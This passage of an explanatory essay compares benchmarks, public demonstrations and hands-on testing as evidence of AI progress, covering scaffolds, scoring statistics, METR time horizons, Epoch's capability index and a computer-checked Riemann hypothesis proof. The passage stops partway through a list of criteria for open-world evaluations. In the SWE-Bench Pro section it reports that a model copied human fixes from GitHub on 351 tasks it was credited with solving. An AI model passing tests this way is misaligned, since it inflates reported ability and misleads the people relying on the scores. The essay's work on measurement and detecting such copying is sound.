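# Judging AI progress from benchmarks, demonstrations and hands-on testing

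## Three kinds of evidence and four kinds of claim

AI progress is the growth in what AI systems can do and how well they do it. No single instrument measures it, and people who follow the field rely on three kinds of evidence. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run on many models to compare them. A *demonstration* is a public report that an AI system did, or failed to do, one particular thing, such as publishing an app or deleting a company's database. *Hands-on testing*, often called vibe-testing, is a person's informal trial of a model on tasks they choose and judge themselves.

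The three kinds of evidence often disagree. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical people who use AI every day, and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores would suggest. Some of that disagreement is about the facts, but much of it arises because people use "AI can do this now" to make several different claims, and because they have tested different things under the same name.

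### Models, scaffolds and elicitation

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It takes in text or images and produces an answer, a prediction or a piece of code. A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a program, it needs other software to show it the files, run the commands it writes and return the results. That surrounding software, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions, is the *scaffold*. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial scaffolds for programming. The free mini-swe-agent is a scaffold with roughly a hundred lines of code.

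An *agent* is a model that takes many steps with tools, such as a browser or a command line, to finish a task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the word has no widely accepted definition. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works with little to no human oversight. This matters for demonstrations, because a person who steps in at the right moment may have done the hard part.

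*Elicitation* is the effort put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, scaffolding, budget and repeated tries. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that without it, testers may significantly underestimate a model. The institute also cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

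So the same model can give quite different results, depending partly on the scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on the same 642 programming tasks under three scaffolds. Between the best and worst scaffold for each model, accuracy differed by 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, which ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Kimi K3's accuracy held fairly steady, but it used twice as much text per solved task under one scaffold as under another.

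The effect can be much larger on other work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher with one scaffold than with another. The gap is 14 points if runs cut short by a software defect count as failures, and the weakest scaffold also came with different web tools. The better scaffolds made the model plan before acting, and with them it recovered more often from mistakes made halfway through these tasks.

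Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The values range from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with a very wide margin of error, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research.

Results also depend on reasoning settings. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user or developer can often choose how much. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on long logic puzzles in two equivalent wordings. At medium and high effort, the model stayed nearly perfect up to puzzles of size 1,024, but at low effort its answers to the two wordings matched only 78% of the time at that size.

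The budget can also affect a model's score. Testers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Raising the limit from one million to ten million added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the gain varied a lot between models. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark that Dan and colleagues later repaired.

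For these reasons Dan and colleagues report scores for a "system", meaning a model with its effort setting and scaffold. "Model X cannot do this" is shorthand for "X did not do it with this scaffold, at this setting, on this budget". Someone using a free chat window may well be testing a different system from the one on the leaderboard, even when the model name is the same.

### Who picks, who judges, how many, who gains

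Benchmark makers pick the tasks, usually before they know how the newest models will do on them. The same fixed rule is used to score hundreds of cases. Developers have the most to gain from a good result, and they also do much of the measuring. *How Do You Measure AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that companies grade and report their own performance. A fixed rule limits how much they can inflate their results, but they can still choose the scaffold, the budget and which scores to publish.

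Whoever reports a demonstration has normally also chosen the task, and has often decided to publish only after seeing the outcome. There is usually only one case. Who judges the result varies a great deal, so it matters who the judge was. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and try to get it published, and Apple's review process decided whether the app reached the store. They call a documented attempt at one long, realistic task like this an open-world evaluation. In other cases the only judge is a company with a product to sell. Reports of failure also come from people with a stake in the result, since a sceptic gains from an embarrassing mistake much as a vendor gains from a success.

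In hands-on testing, one person picks the task and judges the answer, and can decide on the standard after reading it. Correctness was the most common criterion among the people Itzhak and colleagues surveyed (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with the person's own workflow (41%). A tester may try three cases or, over months of daily use, several hundred, though few people keep count. Most testers gain nothing from a flattering verdict because they have to keep using the model afterwards. That changes when they publish the trial as a video or post. Someone who posts only the most striking answer from a week of private trials has given readers a demonstration rather than a hands-on test.

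### Four claims about fixing a bug

"AI can fix a software bug unaided" may mean that AI has done it once (an *existence* claim), that it does it at a given rate (*reliability*), that it is getting better at a given pace (*trend*), or that it changes what people get done (*impact*).

SWE-Bench Pro V2 gives the sentence a definite meaning. The agent receives a written description of a problem in a real project, along with a copy of the project from before a human programmer fixed it, and edits the code. A grader then runs tests that the agent never saw. Tests that failed before the human's fix and passed after it must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass.

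**Existence.** One success is enough, provided that the bug was real, the repair works and the agent made the repair itself. The last condition is easy to overlook. While cleaning up the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the human solution word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had been credited with solving. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, but its original passes on the other 114 were no evidence that it could do the work.

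Failures are much weaker evidence against an existence claim, because a different scaffold might have succeeded. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that no single scaffold got everything right on CORE-Bench, but that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task with one scaffold or another.

**Reliability.** A claim about reliability needs a success rate on a particular kind of task. Claude Opus 5, run in Claude Code, solved all but four of the 642 tasks, or 99.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.4% to 99.8%. The tasks come from 11 open-source projects, and each has a written specification. Engineers had repaired or discarded 480 of the original 731 tasks, many of them because the instructions left out something that the tests required. The result is therefore strong evidence about well-described bugs in that sort of project, but weaker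 evidence about vague reports such as a customer's complaint that "the page is sometimes slow".

A score averaged over tasks also doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measure this separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). If *p* is the share of repeated runs in which an agent solves a given task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and they average this over all tasks. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both score 50% on the benchmark, but the first has a consistency of 1, because every *p* is 1 or 0, and the second has a consistency of 0, because every *p* is 0.5. A user can learn which bugs to give the first agent, but has to check every repair the second one makes.

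Scoring rules can blur the distinction between existence and reliability. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a run as a success if any answer was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, this gave scores about 14 points higher than counting only the first submission. The method is sensible for finding out what a model can achieve, but it is a poor guide to what a user will get on the first try.

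**Trend.** A trend claim compares models of different dates, so everything else has to stay the same. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores on an earlier bug-fixing benchmark rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4 (2025) when both used the same scaffold. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Changing the scaffold along with the model could therefore have produced most of that 24-point rise, or hidden it.

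The direction of a trend is also easier to establish than its pace. The research group METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, double the previous leader's time horizon, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model was better than its predecessors, but nobody could tell how much better, because it had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. This is *saturation*, which occurs when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The bug-fixing benchmark is also saturated, with a score of 99.4%.

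**Impact.** The most direct way to establish an impact claim is a *controlled trial*. For example, a firm could toss a coin for each incoming bug, let its programmers use the agent on heads and forbid it on tails, then compare the hours spent (including time reviewing repairs) and the number of faults that come back. A high success rate is not a substitute for such a trial. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even good evidence that a model has an ability does not show that a benchmark result will hold in practice. Fixing bugs may not have been what slowed the firm down, or reviewing the agent's repairs may take as long as writing them. Conversely, an agent that fails half the time may save many hours if its failures are quick to spot.

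The table sets the three sources against the four claims. It shows what each source could establish if somebody used it carefully.

| | Existence | Reliability | Trend | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark** | Yes, if the agent could not copy the answers | Yes, for the tested system on similar tasks | Yes, while conditions stay fixed and scores have room to rise | No |
| **Demonstration** | Yes, from one well-documented success | Barely: one failure rules out a perfect record | Weakly, from the dates of first successes | Only for the one job it describes |
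| **Hands-on testing** | Yes, at least to the tester's satisfaction | Roughly, for the tester's own tasks, if they keep count | Weakly, if they repeat old tasks on new models | A hint, with no comparison group |

The last column is the weak one. A programmer who uses a model to clear a month's backlog in a week has surely noticed something, but cannot say how the week would have gone without it.

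### Who needs which claim settled

A regulator worried about misuse needs to settle existence claims first, and to test them at the upper limit of what a model can do, because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause harm. Poor elicitation is dangerous here because it makes a model seem safer than it is. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers therefore requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what potential misusers could manage, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

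An employer deciding whether to buy an agent has little use for the best result from 999 attempts. The employer needs to know the agent's success rate on the firm's own work, the consequences of a failure and, ultimately, the agent's impact. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improved a model needs a comparison in which only the model has changed.

The pressing claims for voters are mostly about trend and impact, such as how soon and how much AI will affect jobs, prices and safety. These claims are also among the slowest to settle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may introduce useless or harmful rules if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Voters judging those governments face the same choice, and often rely on a benchmark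 chart, a viral video and their own experience of a chatbot.

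## Why some observers rely on benchmarks

People who put benchmarks first value them because the tasks and the scoring rule stay the same. Other people can therefore repeat the test, and this month's result can go on the same chart as one from years ago. METR's chart of time horizons, for example, goes back to GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nobody could draw such a chart from demonstrations, because nobody tries the same feat on every new model and publishes all the failures.

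A fixed test can also produce a dull or unwelcome result. Epoch AI, a research institute that builds benchmarks and tracks AI trends, has a benchmark called EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a long strategic board game. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that the models are not bad at the game initially but have learned little, if anything, from repeated play. Benchmarks can also help explain successes. On MirrorCode, models rebuild large software packages from scratch, and they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the models' reasoning is already quite flexible.

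Common scales also let forecasters publish predictions that can be proved wrong more clearly than "AI will get a lot better this year." In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

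The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a historical case for benchmarks, though with large concessions. He writes that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians advised researchers to keep test data locked away, because people who see a test many times can fit their models to its quirks. Machine-learning researchers instead put their tests on the internet and competed on them for years.

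*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) treats the deep-learning revolution of the 2010s as a triumph for benchmarks. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat every rival at classifying pictures on the ImageNet benchmark, and much of the field changed direction.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark on which the leading AI methods did no better than "dumb" statistical ones, a result that contributed to years of scarce funding. In the magazine's summary, Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". They have driven progress by giving researchers something to compete on, but competition also rewards gaming. Over time, Hardt writes, researchers may build models that exploit accidental features of the test data, and the resulting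 scores mislead most when people use them to compare humans with machines. For many reasons, results may also not carry over to the real world. He therefore defends benchmarks mainly as a way to compare models with one another.

### How much of a score is chance

A model that solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks would score slightly differently on another set of tasks of the same kind. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a range of about two standard errors either way will contain the true rate roughly 95% of the time. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the range is about 3.5 points either way. With 50 tasks, it is about 11 points either way, so ten times as many tasks make the score only about three times as precise.

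Suppose two models score 80% and 83%, each on its own set of 500 tasks. The uncertainty in the difference is 4.8 points either way, so the second model may not be better. If both took the same 500 tasks, the tester can compare them more precisely by looking only at the tasks that just one of them solved. Say the second model alone solved 25 and the first alone solved 10. The difference is still 3 points, but its uncertainty falls to about 2.3, which is enough to tell the models apart. Readers can check this only if the tester publishes results task by task. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, includes proper statistical comparison among its eight recommendations.

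The formula assumes that tasks are independent, and often they aren't. If 500 tasks come in 100 groups of five, and a model always solves either all five or none, the benchmark provides only as much information as 100 independent tasks. The margin on a score of 80% is then about 8 points. METR's tasks fall into similar groups, called families, so it resamples whole families as well as single tasks and runs when it computes its intervals.

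### Why percentages cannot show acceleration

More tasks make a score more precise, but equal gains in score may still reflect different amounts of improvement. A rise from 50% to 60% and one from 85% to 95% both mean ten more tasks completed in every hundred, but the second may take a much bigger improvement. The table shows five imaginary models, each better than the last by the same amount. Their scores on two benchmarks follow the same S-shaped (logistic) curve.

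| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easier benchmark** | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| **Harder benchmark** | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Both rows are for the same five models. Progress seems to be slowing on the easier benchmark, where the gains shrink from 23 points to 3, and speeding up on the harder one, where they grow from 3 points to 23.

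A higher score is still decent evidence that one model is better than another. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that anyone who says progress is speeding up needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. METR and Epoch AI have each tried to build something closer to one.

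### Measuring tasks in human time

METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice, while an hour of work is easy to understand. Task length could also be expected to matter because, as METR observed in its post on the paper (2025), agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

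The first step is to time people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years of experience on average, and has them attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one. METR then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *P* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes, the curve is

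log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by β each time task length doubles, so β describes how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and α is the value of the left side when *t* = 1. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β and the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

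An agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a time horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. On the curve, its chance of success is 92% for an 8-minute task, 77% for a 32-minute task and 23% for a task of eight and a half hours. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time would have to keep to tasks under about 26 minutes, a fifth of its time horizon.

People often misread that headline figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, so the two hours are what a new hire or a freelancer would need. Someone who knows the project might need much less. The tasks are mostly self-contained software engineering, machine learning and security work that a program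 can mark.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at the agent's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Measuring ability against difficulty

Epoch AI starts from benchmarks that already exist. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a capability index, or ECI, that puts models on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks. The index gives each model *m* an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. As Lewis sets it out, the expected score is

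score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

where σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose every steepness is 1, and Model A scores 88% on an old benchmark while Model B scores 50%. On the logistic curve, those scores put A two units above the benchmark's difficulty and B level with it, so A is two units ahead of B. A also scores 27% on a new benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the new benchmark is three units harder than the old one. Model C takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, one unit above its difficulty. C is therefore two units ahead of A and four ahead of B, even though B and C have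 no benchmark in common. Epoch AI does this for all its models and benchmarks at once, choosing the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the scores.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for every model. It adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards to the developers' figures, because developers may publish only flattering ones. On November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore leads GPT-5 by 24 points, more than the 20 points separating GPT-5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

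According to Epoch AI, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that this holds only because Epoch AI assumed a logistic curve of the same shape for every benchmark. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. He grants that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the measure changes along with the models.

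A single number is a reasonable summary only because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across subjects that seem unrelated. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Models may have something like the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests, or AI companies may work hard on every important subject before each release, for instance by buying training data for each, so that all the scores go up at once. A high index is a good sign for work that no benchmark covers if there is a general factor, but if companies raise the scores subject by subject, a buyer may learn very little from it about a subject that nobody worked on.

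A single score also hides some unevenness. A model that scores 155 overall can have the mathematics scores expected of a model at 160. The single scale works even less well when it includes people, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. For that reason, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four.

### Has progress sped up?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI looked for a change of pace by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later ones. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and a combined mathematics score. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models that write out their reasoning before answering and one for those that don't. The line for reasoning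 models was two to three times as steep. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training is easiest, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks.

Lewis suggests that part of the acceleration could come from the tests themselves. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average their scores rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as those of older benchmarks. METR's suite has a similar change between its easiest quarter, which consists of very short software actions, and the longer tasks that follow, which probably separate models more sharply. Models reached those longer tasks at about the time the acceleration began. If he is right, the index and the time horizon agree partly because they share a flaw.

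The fourth measure, built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. That fits Lewis's account, because it uses the same benchmark throughout. But it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace would have been hard to detect.

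*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) The first reasoning models came out in 2024, during the earlier period, so their arrival can explain at most part of the difference. A change in the mix of benchmarks could also contribute.

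### How far the time-horizon trend can be read

The time horizon is the measure people most often extrapolate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes. Its usefulness for extrapolation depends on the tasks used to measure it.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling time (how long the longest time horizon takes to double) under the old and new suites. The last column converts the new suite's doubling time into growth per year.

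| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

In both columns, the 2019 row uses old estimates for the earliest models. For models since 2023, the new tasks alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth, because estimates for older models fell and estimates for recent ones rose. The choice of starting year matters even more. Over two years, the slowest rate in the table multiplies the time horizon by 13 and the fastest by about 300. Every version shows rapid exponential growth, but a forecast depends mostly on which row the forecaster picks.

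The suite also has few hard tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and used estimates for the other 26. The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, about 5 to 66 hours, reflects this shortage. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and there were few. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is nearly 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to tell whether Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it.

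When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. It published a successor suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

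Outside analysts have twice re-examined the method behind the older chart. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned the straight line in METR's formula, which assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the line with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models in their data, and better predicted results they had held back. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

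A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. METR's estimates put GPT-4 at about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour in early 2025, so models crossed the flat stretch during those two years, and some of the growth may reflect fairly small gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially, but they find that the same multiple can represent different gains in ability. A similar flat stretch could lie among the long tasks, where there is much less data to detect it.

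The other reanalysis concerns the human times, which METR treats as exact. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. An error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, putting Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours before counting any other uncertainty. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who give up on a task would have needed longer than those who finish it.

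If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, and the doubling time doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. The times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

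Because the old suite is near its ceiling, some forecasters have extended the trend by converting ECI scores into time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5, at 150 points, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's January suite. At that rate, a model at 174 points would have a time horizon of roughly 100 hours, far longer than the suite could have measured.

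There is some evidence that such conversions run too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models can complete in real research work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may arise because real research is messier than METR's tasks, so the conversion isn't necessarily wrong by a factor of 33 on the kind of task METR uses. Still, the comparison shows that a company could badly misjudge its own projects by reading a time horizon off an extended line.

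## Why some observers rely on demonstrations of new abilities

A time horizon of 100 hours, extrapolated from a trend, is a guess about tasks that hardly anyone has given a model. Observers who give priority to demonstrations would rather give an agent one such task and see whether it succeeds.

Some observers rely on demonstrations because one verified success refutes the claim that AI cannot do something, no matter how many attempts failed first. That claim covers every possible attempt, with any model, scaffold or budget. A verified success refutes it even when the developer reports results selectively. If a company tries its model on fifty famous problems and announces only the one it solved, readers learn almost nothing about the model's success rate, but they do learn that it solved that problem.

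A success is good evidence of ability only if luck could not easily have produced it. Picking the right answer out of four shows very little, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, but guessing would almost never produce a working app or a long, valid proof.

Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. If an agent fails at a task 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 14%, since an agent with that rate has a one-in-20 chance of failing every time. This estimate also applies only to the system tested.

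### The best case and the average

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds on 2% of its attempts therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The 2% matters to an office worker who will try once, while the 87% matters to anyone who can make 100 attempts and tell when one has worked, such as a burglar trying combinations on a safe.

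Repeated tries can bring out a system's best performance, and Kapoor and colleagues also count generous budgets and human help with incidental obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out). They argue that measuring average performance and finding the best case call for different tests. Testers need dozens or hundreds of tasks, all run under the same conditions, to measure an average. For the best case, they need one demanding task and enough money and support for the agent to get past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

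Cost keeps many long tasks out of benchmarks. The team's iPhone app experiment cost about $1,000, and a C compiler that Claude agents built at Anthropic cost about $20,000. A benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost between $100,000 and $2 million for each model tested. Some tasks are also too hard to reproduce in a test environment because they depend on strangers, official forms or a company's review staff.

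The practical argument for looking at the best case is that it gives early warning. What an agent can do today with a large budget and a patient team may soon be cheap and routine, and Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to have time to prepare. Estimating how much time they will have requires evidence of a trend, which a single success cannot provide.

### A proof that a computer checked

The value of a demonstration depends on how well it is verified, and the strongest verification so far came with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, every zero lies on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6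 and so on.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to get through it. Nobody had to. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's tools and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof on four grounds:

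1. The statement is the right one. A flawless proof of the wrong sentence would be worthless, but Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
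4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers carry a guarantee of their own: a formal proof, which assumes set theory, that no false proof can get past them.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker verified the entire proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Sutherland, who is at MIT, also posted the exported proof and the commands, so anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test. A separate check at the University of Waterloo, which Rubinstein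 (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also finished without errors. Both men used Claude Code to run their checks, but this doesn't make the checks circular, because the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever starts them.

The result is therefore beyond doubt, and it is hard to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, as noting that people had named this problem in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign. After earlier proofs, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters were still predicting a proof in 2035 a week before it appeared. He also predicts that the same methods will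 make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. That may prove right, but it is a claim about many other tasks and needs evidence from them.

The checkers tested the proof, but outsiders depend on Alpöge for the history of how it was produced. He says he wanted to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that he steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting. By his account, Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps and was well ahead of him by the end. As a mathematician, he has an incentive to claim more of the credit, and as an Anthropic employee, he has an incentive to give more of it to Claude. The demonstration shows that an expert mathematician and Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis together. Whether Claude could have done it alone or with a weaker partner is a separate question, and a log of the work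 would be the natural evidence for answering it.

People also knew that the theorem was true well before anyone had written a complete explanation of why in ordinary mathematical prose. By November 22, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove outright. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic quickly used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

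### Open-world evaluations

Most work has no proof checker. A person has to decide whether an app, a report or a research paper is good enough, and has to find out how much of it the agent did. The open-world evaluation is an attempt to do this carefully. Kapoor and colleagues define it by five loose criteria, and an experiment need not meet all of them:

- The agent works in the real world and not in a sandbox, an isolated environment built for testing.
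- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is one task, or a handful.
- People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle.
- The verdict comes mainly from a close reading of the agent's log, the record of what it did, and not from an average score.

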